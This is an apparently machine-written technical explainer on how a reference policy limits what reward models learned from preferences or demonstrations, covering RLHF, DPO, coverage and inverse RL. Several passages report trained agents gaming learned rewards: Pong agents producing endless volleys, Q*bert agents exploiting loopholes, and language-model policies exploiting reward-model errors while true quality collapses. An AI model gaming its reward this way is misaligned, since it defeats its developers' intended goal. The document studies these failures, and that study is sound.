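# Exploration bias in reward learning from preferences: how a reference policy limits what a reward model can learn

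## How a reward model is learned from a reference policy's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success. A person compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one. Training then fits a scoring function, the reward model, to thousands of such choices, and adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

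The reference policy that produces the behaviour being compared is usually an earlier version of the same system or a model that imitates a human demonstrator. The preference labels therefore carry information mostly about what this policy tends to do. Exploration bias is the resulting error in the reward model's scores, which are unreliable, either too low or too high, for behaviour that the policy seldom or never produced. Training on those scores passes the error on to the finished system.

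A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A language model is a policy over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the fixed policy that supplies the first data, and later training often keeps the new policy close to it. For language models, it is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model trained further on examples of good answers. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. For a language model, it is a prompt and its response.

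### From labelled pairs to a reward

The usual template for the pipeline is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts (a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs). Most of those responses came from the supervised models, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

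Theorists work with a simplified version of this process. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), each training example consists of a prompt, two independent responses from the reference policy, and one binary label showing which response is preferred.

To get from labels to a reward, one needs an assumption about how judges choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap:

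$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to pick either. With a gap of one unit, the better response wins about 73% of the time, and with a gap of three, about 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that the judge perceives each reward plus a random error drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and picks the response with the larger sum. The formula excludes some real behaviour, since a judge who follows it cannot reliably prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

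The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If every pair had the same reward gap and the contractors' errors were independent, that rate would correspond to a gap of about 1.6 units. A one-unit advantage is therefore modest, and a single label is weak evidence of it.

Fitting the reward model means choosing the function $r$ under which the observed labels are most probable. Writing $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser, training minimises

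$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

In practice $r$ is a neural network. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer of the supervised model and trained the result to output one number per response. In a cross-validation test, such models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% accurate for other contractors, so they generalized well to new people. Because the test varied the judges but not the source of the responses, it doesn't measure accuracy on responses of a kind that the InstructGPT models would not have written.

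Only differences in reward enter the loss, so adding a constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This shift is harmless because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows, it changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the training objective described below. According to Zeng and colleagues, fixing the reward of one action makes the maximum-likelihood reward unique, but this can hold only if a chain of comparisons links every other action to the fixed one. A response that no judge compared appears in no term of $\mathcal{L}$, so if each response had its own freely adjustable score, that response could take any score without making the fit worse.

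### From a reward to a policy

The next stage trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The standard objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departure. (Some papers write $\eta$ for $1/\beta$, and others write $\eta$ for $\beta$ itself.)

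Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) make the same point about accuracy in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. A finite dataset cannot cover the whole space of prompts and responses, so the learned reward matches the true reward only on some distributions, mainly the one that supplied the data.

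The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, so developers approximate the solution with reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The exact solution multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, no finite reward can raise that probability.

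Rafailov and colleagues solved this formula for the reward, which gives $\beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and noticed that the term in $Z(x)$ cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and so trains the policy straight from the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling along the way:

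$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

### An example with two actions

Suppose there is one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, and B is better by one unit of reward.

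Two independent draws from the reference policy are both A about 98% of the time, and one A and one B about 2% of the time (2 × 0.99 × 0.01). A judge who labels 100 pairs can therefore expect to compare A with B twice, and has roughly a 13% chance of never comparing them. Of 1,000 pairs, about 980 compare A with itself and only about 20 yield useful labels, enough to estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of about 0.5.

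If exactly one A–B label exists, the likelihood has no maximum, because a larger reward gap in favour of the winning response always fits better. The estimated gap therefore grows to whatever limit the designer has placed on the reward, and 27% of the time it favours the wrong response.

Now take the reward as given and apply the formula for the best policy. The table shows how often that policy produces B.

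| Penalty weight β | B scored one unit above A (the truth) | B scored the same as A | B scored one unit below A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1% | under 0.0001% |

In the column with the true reward, the policy hardly moves at β = 1, although the reward model is perfect. Switching entirely to B would add 0.99 to the expected reward, but the KL divergence of that switch is log 100, or about 4.6, so the penalty would far exceed the gain. At β = 0.1 the penalty for the same switch is only 0.46, which is less than the gain. The two responses become equally likely at a β of about 0.22. The objective itself keeps the policy near A, an effect we call *penalty bias*.

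The result in the middle column has a different cause, *data bias*. If no judge ever compared B, the comparisons contain no information about it. If the reward model then happens to score B the same as A, B stays at 1% for every value of β, because there is no learned difference in reward for a looser penalty to amplify.

A small β removes penalty bias, but it also magnifies the reward model's errors. In the right-hand column, a mistaken score reduces B's probability to almost zero. If B is instead the worse response and the reward model mistakenly scores it one unit higher, the trained policy gives B 99.6% of the time at β = 0.1, but only 2.7% of the time at β = 1. Penalty bias therefore protects against data bias, but it also makes the policy ignore correct high scores along with mistaken ones.

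Calling the penalty a source of bias assumes that the goal is to maximise plain reward. Under the regularised objective $J$, giving B 2.7% of the time at β = 1 is correct. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) focus on small β because they want policies that can depart meaningfully from the reference, and they note that guarantees about $J$ carry over to plain reward when β is small enough. Someone who trusts the reference policy more than the labels would want a large β and would not consider its effect a bias.

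### Coverage and the states a policy visits

The 1% in the example has a standard generalisation. *Coverage* describes how much of the behaviour that matters, above all the best behaviour, the data-collecting policy produces with non-negligible probability. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the largest ratio between a policy's probabilities and the reference policy's:

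$$C(\pi) = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

A large value means poor coverage. The ratio is 1/0.01 = 100 for a policy that always gives B, and about 1.01 for one that always gives A. The ratio is useful because it relates a reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses to its average error on another policy's responses. If a reward model is exactly right about A and wrong by one unit about B, its average error is only 0.01 on the reference policy's responses but 1 on the always-B policy's responses, a hundred times as large.

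Theorems differ in how many policies they require the data to cover well. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) distinguishes all-policy coverage, where the data must cover every policy the learner might consider, from single-policy coverage, where the learner is guaranteed to do at least as well as any policy that the data cover well. Algorithms with no built-in protection against overestimated rewards typically need all-policy coverage. Song and colleagues use an intermediate condition that bounds the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. They warn that a small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio. For example, at a divergence of 0.1, 1% of a policy's responses can be of a kind that the reference policy produces 22,000 times less often.

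For language models these ratios can be enormous. If the reference policy gives each of a response's 100 tokens a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about one in $10^{30}$, and a policy that always gave it would have a ratio of about $10^{30}$. This ratio overstates the difficulty, because a reward model that has learned from many close paraphrases will probably score this response sensibly too. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) therefore describe each response by a list of numerical features, assume that reward is a weighted sum of them, and examine which features, or combinations of features, differed between the compared responses. By this measure, a response is poorly covered if it differs from the others in a way that the compared responses seldom did, regardless of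 how rare its exact wording is.

Tasks with several steps add a complication, because a policy's actions determine which situations it gets into. Zhu and colleagues define the states a policy visits through its *occupancy measure*, the expected number of visits to each state $s$ over a run of $H$ steps:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{h=0}^{H} P(s_h = s \mid \pi)$$

A robot that always turns left at the first junction has an occupancy of zero for every state down the right-hand corridor. Its data contain no information about the right turn or anything beyond it. Much of the theory for language models avoids this problem by treating the prompt as the only state and the whole response as one action, so every policy visits the same states. Xie and colleagues instead treat each token as an action and each unfinished response as a state. In this setup, a model that never starts a response with "I don't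 know" never visits the states that follow those words.

### Fixed data, fresh data and passive exploration

*Offline* learning uses a fixed set of comparisons, while *online* learning collects new ones as the policy changes. In each online round, the current policy produces two responses to a prompt, a judge labels them, and training produces a new policy from all the comparisons collected so far. Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Claude and Llama 2 ran this kind of loop roughly weekly. InstructGPT was trained mostly offline, with some later data mixed in.

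Song and colleagues use "online" for a method that draws fresh responses from the current policy but scores them with a reward model trained once on old labels. The fresh responses help keep the KL penalty accurate, but they cannot correct the data bias in the two-action example. If the reward model scores B the same as A because no judge ever compared them, it will keep doing so however many new Bs the policy produces. Only new labels, which cost money, can change that.

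DPO is in a similar position when it trains on offline data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that good responses missing from the dataset have "zero gradient signal", meaning that no term in the loss pushes their probability up or down. This is strictly true if each response has its own adjustable probability. In a neural network, all responses share parameters, so training on other pairs also changes the probability of a missing response, and no judge has checked whether that change is in the right direction.

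Xie and colleagues call it *passive exploration* when an online method draws its new comparisons from the current policy and adds nothing to seek out novelty. In the example, this helps once a few labels favour B, because the policy then gives B more often, the next batch contains more A–B pairs, and the estimate sharpens. But the first Bs have to turn up by chance, and an unlucky first label makes the policy give B even less often. Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail even in a problem with only two actions.

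Researchers disagree about what to do with responses like B, and some of their remedies work in opposite directions. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) observes that even its own offline and online objectives handle errors in the learned reward "in seemingly opposite ways". Some researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, would lower the estimated reward of actions that are rare in the data, so that the trained policy avoids them unless there is solid evidence in their favour. Others would rely on fresh, labelled samples from the policy as it improves, without lowering or raising the estimated reward. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) sets out to prove that this approach is efficient. Xie and colleagues would reward the policy during training for trying responses whose value is still uncertain.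 Where the existing data are thin, Xiong and colleagues would have the main policy follow the best current estimate of the reward, and would choose the other response in each pair for how informative the comparison would be for the reward model.

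## What a learned reward says about behaviour missing from its data

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and judges label 100 pairs, every one of which sets A against B. B wins 73 of them. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -73 \log \sigma(r_B - r_A) - 27 \log \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The loss is lowest when B scores about one unit above A, but $r_C$ can take any value because no comparison included C. Ten thousand more comparisons of A with B would make the estimate of the gap between them more precise but still wouldn't constrain $r_C$.

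The trained reward model still outputs a score for C, which depends on the network's starting values, any penalty the designer places on large scores, and how the network generalizes to C from A and B. The table below shows four cases. In the first two, each response has its own adjustable score, and the scores for A and B start at zero. In the other two, the score is 0.01 units per word, which fits the labels perfectly well if A has 100 words and B has 200. The last column uses the formula for the best policy, with β = 0.25 and a reference policy that gives C 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

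| What determines C's score | C's score relative to B | How often the trained policy gives C |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score, starting at 0 | −0.5 | 0.27% |
| Its own score, starting at 1.5 | +1 | 52% |
| Word count, and C has 400 words | +2 | 98% |
| Word count, and C has 50 words | −1.5 | 0.005% |

A weak penalty on squared scores gives nearly the same result as the first row, because it pulls C's score to zero, halfway between those of A and B. All four reward models assign the same probability to the labels, and no test on new A–B pairs could distinguish them. The first and last models make the policy neglect C even if it is the best response, while the other two make the policy adopt C even if it is the worst.

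Overrating is easier to notice than neglect. If the scores of 1,000 untried responses are each wrong by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, the largest overestimate will be about 3.2 units. Policy training raises the probability of whatever scores highest, so it tends to favour an overrated response. Neglect is harder to see because a good response with too low a score never turns up in the policy's output, so nobody watching the run notices the error. Most recorded failures are therefore cases of overrating, but this doesn't show that neglect is rare or minor.

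### A reward model trained only on early play

One of the earliest examples is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied reward learning from preferences to Atari games and simulated robots. They normally gathered comparisons throughout training, from one- to two-second clips of the agent's latest play. In one variant, they gathered comparisons only at the beginning. They report that this "can lead to bizarre behavior that is undesirable" by the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long volleys.

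The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so careless judges cannot explain the result. A likely explanation, which the paper does not test, is that the agent loses most rallies early in training, so early clips would contain many lost points and few winning shots. A reward model could learn from comparing such clips that returning the ball is better than missing it, but it would learn little about how to win a point. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

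### Rewards that fail new agents

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that collecting comparisons throughout training does not guarantee a sound reward either. They called the agent that supplies the clips the *sampler*. After the sampler finished training, they froze the learned reward and used it to train a *relearner*, a new agent that starts from random behaviour. They then scored both agents by the true reward.

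A sampler can perform well even when its learned reward is flawed, because the two are trained together. If the sampler drifts into behaviour that the reward overrates, the next batch of clips contains that behaviour and new labels can correct its score. By the end, the reward only has to maintain the sampler's existing behaviour. A relearner has to learn that behaviour starting from random movement, with no new labels to correct the reward during training.

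The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward and loses reward for the force it uses. Each run collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips over 50 rounds, with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model applied to the true reward. The researchers varied the sampler's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each resulting reward. Samplers with larger budgets earned more true reward, but the relearners trained on the corresponding learned rewards earned less.

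McKinney and colleagues suspect that the better samplers produced data that were too uniformly good. In an example dataset from an 8-million-step run, the clips clustered at high true reward, whereas the clips from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range more evenly. The reward network may have overfitted to the differences among good gaits and learned little about the transition from flailing to running, where a relearner begins. The researchers compared example datasets but didn't test this hypothesis directly, for instance by adding poor clips to the 8-million-step data to see whether the relearners recovered.

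The effect also did not appear in a simpler task, a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent walks from one corner to another. More sampler training did not noticeably harm the relearners there, although the learned reward did begin to move away from the true one after 400,000 steps. This was measured by EPIC distance, which ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that cannot change the best policy. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in so small a task, the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round or explores so little that reward learning fails altogether.

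If their explanation of HalfCheetah is right, an agent that simply maximises the learned reward needs that reward to be reliable for the bad behaviour it will try first, as well as for the best behaviour. The 8-million-step data contained plenty of good running, which is what single-policy coverage requires, but that was not enough. The Pong test data probably had the opposite gap, with too little good play.

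A second task, called "stay inside", shows more clearly how the network fills in missing data. In a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a two-cell doorway, the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers mostly stayed there, so few comparisons involved the outside room. McKinney and colleagues ran the experiment with 20 random seeds. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The networks had given spuriously high scores to some cells in the outside room, and the failed relearners went there. The researchers computed each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so poor training of the relearner cannot explain these failures, though it might explain those in HalfCheetah.

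The network's design explains such errors. Each cell is a separate input with its own first-layer weights. If a cell never appears in a comparison, its weights keep their random starting values, while training changes the later layers that turn those values into a score. The result is close to the second row of the table, where C's score depends on its starting value.

Replacing the single network with the average of five removed the failures, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Each of the five networks trained on its own random resample of the comparisons, so their errors in the outside room partly cancelled. If the errors were independent, averaging would cut their typical size by more than half, and the largest overestimate across roughly 200 outside cells would fall from about 2.7 times a single network's typical error to about 1.2 times. The samplers performed about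 the same with or without the ensemble, so evaluating them alone would not have shown the improvement.

Both tasks are simple, and HalfCheetah's true reward is close to a weighted sum of the network's inputs. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the same mechanism causes retraining failures in harder tasks.

### Accuracy on other policies' responses

For language models, the nearest equivalent of the outside room is text missing from the reward model's training data. Nobody can directly measure the true quality of a response, so researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They train a smaller reward model on the gold model's labels and can then check it against the gold model at any point in training.

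Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used this setup to test a reward model on the responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning. They counted a response as unsupported if it contained any token with essentially zero probability at that point under the distribution of the reward model's training data. They paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the reward model picked the same winner as the gold model. In three runs, it agreed with the gold model on 75.9%, 71.6% and 74.8% of the pairs with supported responses, but on only 58.1%, 62.3% and 59.0% of those with unsupported responses, where guessing would give 50%. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

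Ensembles gave less protection here than in the grid. Dai and colleagues combined four reward models that differed only in their random seed, and the policy still exploited errors in the combined score. Averaging cancels errors caused by the random seed, but not errors the models share. If all four reward length, as in the third row of the table, they will all overrate the same long response.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of summaries from the supervised fine-tuned policy, then trained the policy against it with a standard algorithm. As the KL divergence from the starting policy grew, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own summaries gradually fell towards 50%. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then collapsed.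 Smaller reward models became inaccurate faster.

Accuracy may fall in this way because the reward model gets worse at judging the new text, or because the policy's responses become so alike that any judge would struggle to rank them. The collapse in gold reward suggests that similarity alone does not explain the fall. Similarity is less of a problem in Dai and colleagues' comparison, because one response in each pair always comes from the initial policy. Both results still depend on a gold model that may itself misjudge unusual text.

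A reward model that loses accuracy can still be useful. In the tests by Ono and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the same standard algorithm raised its win rate against human-written summaries from 35.6% to 89.9%. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general chatbot instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate fell from 37.8% to 26.9% during training. The reward model's usefulness depends on how much the policy can improve before it reaches responses that the reward model misjudges.

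Accuracy figures do not show which responses benefit from a reward model's errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives a partial answer. It found that a reward model ranks text from its base model, the language model it was built from, slightly higher than other reward models do. Reward models trained on preference data that included responses from the Tulu family of models also ranked Tulu text higher than models trained on another dataset did. The base model still had an effect after the researchers separated the reward models by training data. The starting point therefore influences scores in large networks too, although here it is a pretrained model's familiarity with certain text rather than the random noise in the grid.

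The designer's choice of penalty also matters. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty on the sum of the reward model's scores. Labels don't constrain that sum, yet the penalty improved accuracy in all four tested combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and responses.

Even small changes to the text can make a reward model less accurate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which replacing some words in the responses with random words lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. Random words only crudely imitate another policy's style. The survey also reports a more direct test, in which the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy generalised worse than a separate reward model to responses from a different policy, with drops of up to 7%.

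Training on data from several policies narrows the gap. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a predictor of whether an AI agent's run will succeed, and measures how often it ranks a successful run above a failed one. When its training runs came from a single language model, the predictor scored 0.795 on runs from a model it had not seen. With training runs from two models, it scored 0.835, close to the roughly 0.86 it scored on runs from familiar models. All the models had attempted the same tasks, so the improvement came from seeing different ways of doing them. Unfamiliar tasks were a bigger obstacle than unfamiliar models. On benchmarks missing from the training data, the predictor did no better than one whose text encoder had not been trained this way, however many benchmarks the training data included.

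### Missing data and limited networks

In the three-response example, the reward model errs about C because it has no data on C. A reward model can also err about responses in its data if the network is too limited to fit them all. It then fits the common ones best. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this second error can persist even with unlimited labels from the starting policy, because the reward function that best fits the starting policy's responses need not be the one that best fits the trained policy's.

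Their remedy reuses the old labels with new weights. Each labelled pair counts in proportion to how much more likely the current policy $\pi$ is than the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to produce it:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In an illustrative task, an action is a point on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward network has only four hidden units. The network's accuracy was high around the starting policy but fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Retraining on reweighted data restored accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

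The evidence from language models is weaker. On summarisation, the full method raised the win rate from 59.6% to 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. But the method also makes the KL penalty measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. That change alone, with the old reward model, reached 67.5%. These are single runs, and to keep the weights from varying wildly, Ackermann and colleagues had flattened them so heavily that they were almost equal. A pair that had become $10^{43}$ times less likely would still have kept about 90% of its weight. Most of the gain over ordinary training therefore seems to come from the looser penalty. No amount of tuning can make reweighting help if no labelled pair contains C, because there is nothing to give more weight to.

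### When accuracy carries over

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which tend to come from the same sources as the training data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) examines language models that act as judges and finds that a judge with higher accuracy of this kind does not necessarily train a better policy. In one test, an early version of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later, more accurate version. The paper notes that a shift in the policy's responses could explain such results, but its experiments do not isolate that cause.

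Some rewards stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 of its answers against an answer key that the reward never used. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy never found a type of answer that the judge overrated on average. Correctness may be an unusually favourable case, because a judge that can work out the right answer needs little experience of a particular policy's style. The policy also had only 100 steps in which to drift.

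## What demonstrations leave undetermined

Designers can also learn a reward from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person or another agent doing the task. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, they look for a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Like comparisons, demonstrations contain no information about behaviour that nobody tried. Comparisons don't determine the score of such behaviour, but the standard method for learning from demonstrations lowers it.

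### A choice among all paths

That method comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the demonstrator picks a whole path $\zeta$ with probability

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{r(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{r(\zeta')}}$$

where the sum runs over every path the demonstrator could have taken. Fitting then means finding the reward under which the demonstrations are most probable. The name refers to the principle behind the formula: of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average behaviour, it favours particular paths as little as possible.

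Suppose three paths lead to a goal, and 100 demonstrations include 90 of the left path, 10 of the right and none of the third. The log-likelihood is

$$90\,r_L + 10\,r_R - 100 \log\big(e^{r_L} + e^{r_R} + e^{r_T}\big)$$

The fit improves as the predicted probabilities approach 90%, 10% and zero. Matching the first two requires a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the rewards for left and right. No finite reward $r_T$ gives the third path a probability of zero. The slope of the log-likelihood in $r_T$ is −100 times the predicted probability of the third path. This is always negative, so lowering $r_T$ always improves the fit, and $r_T$ falls without limit. This happens even if the third path is the best one and the demonstrators had never heard of it.

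If judges had instead compared left with right 100 times and preferred left 90 times, the Bradley-Terry model would give the same gap of ln 9, but $r_T$ would not appear in the loss, because the Bradley-Terry formula is the path formula with only two paths in the sum. Demonstrations lower the third path's estimated reward only because the model assumes that the demonstrator could have chosen it every time.

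A penalty on large rewards keeps the third path's fitted reward from falling without limit. If the designer subtracts half the sum of the squared rewards from the log-likelihood, the fitted rewards are about 2.0 for left, −0.2 for right and −1.9 for the third path. With ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions, the third path's reward drops to about −3.1. More demonstrations therefore lower the fitted reward of an untried path, whereas more comparisons of A with B had no effect on C.

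Ziebart and colleagues make the reward a weighted sum of a path's features, so the rewards of different paths cannot be set independently. For example, suppose the only feature is the number of scenic miles, and the left path has one, the right none and the third two. The best-fitting weight is then about −0.15 per mile, which ranks right above left even though nine in ten demonstrators went left. A positive weight would rank left above right, but it would also predict that the third path is more popular than either.

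It therefore matters which paths the designer includes in the sum. Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and summed only over a limited class of "reasonably good paths" to save computation. Training does not directly lower the reward of a route outside that class. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route matched an average of 79% of the distance driven, compared with 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. This test measures how well the reward predicts what drivers do, not whether they knew the best roads. The approach caught on, and by 2022 a close relative was the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

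### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Without the assumption about path probabilities, demonstrations determine much less. Suppose the demonstrator always goes left, and the designer assumes only that this is optimal. Then the reward for left must be at least as high as the reward for either of the other two paths. Rewards of (1, 0, 0), (1, 0.99, −5) and (0, 0, 0) for the left, right and third paths all meet this condition, so the demonstrations don't determine how the right and third paths compare.

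Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Requiring the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, as the tutorial *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the remaining rewards. One is a penalty that favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

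The maximum-entropy model resolves the ambiguity by adding an assumption about the demonstrator, not by adding evidence. At the best fit, the model's average feature counts equal the demonstrator's, so if reward is a weighted sum of those features, the learner does exactly as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are. That is reassuring if the demonstrator is an expert, but it gives no reason to expect the learner to do better.

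### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method intended to surpass the demonstrator. T-REX takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to train a reward network to give higher-ranked demonstrations more total reward. A new agent then trains on this reward with no further labels. The hope is that the same features that distinguish mediocre play from poor play also distinguish good play from mediocre play.

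For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 full games played by partly trained agents and ranked them by true score. They hid the on-screen score from the network, and for most games trained it on 6,000 pairs of short excerpts. T-REX outscored the best demonstration in seven games, including Breakout (221 points to 32) and Enduro (587 to 84). It scored zero in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. These figures are the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse.

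Results on simulated robots were also mixed. Given nine very poor demonstrations of HalfCheetah, the best of which covered a distance of 12.5, an agent trained with T-REX covered 46.9, while one trained on the true reward covered 199. With the better of two sets of demonstrations for Ant, a four-legged robot, the T-REX agent covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

Brown and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on play much better than any demonstration. In five Atari games, the learned reward kept rising with the true score. The match was weaker in Hero, Q\*bert and Pong. In Pong, the reward was higher for long games with no clear winner, much as in the earlier test with early comparisons only. Yet T-REX scored 32,346 in Q\*bert, against 800 for the best demonstration, because the agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board,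 which no demonstration contained. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward reflected the aim of the game.

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need to rank demonstrations by hand. Its method, D-REX, trains a policy to copy the demonstrator and then makes it take random actions with increasing frequency. D-REX ranks the resulting trajectories by the amount of noise, assuming that more noise means worse performance, and passes them to T-REX. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In HalfCheetah, it scored 973 against the best demonstration's 188. The exception was Pong, where the agent lost by 9.5 points on average and the best demonstration had won by 14. In Q\*bert, the agent again got an enormous score by exploiting a loophole.

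The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

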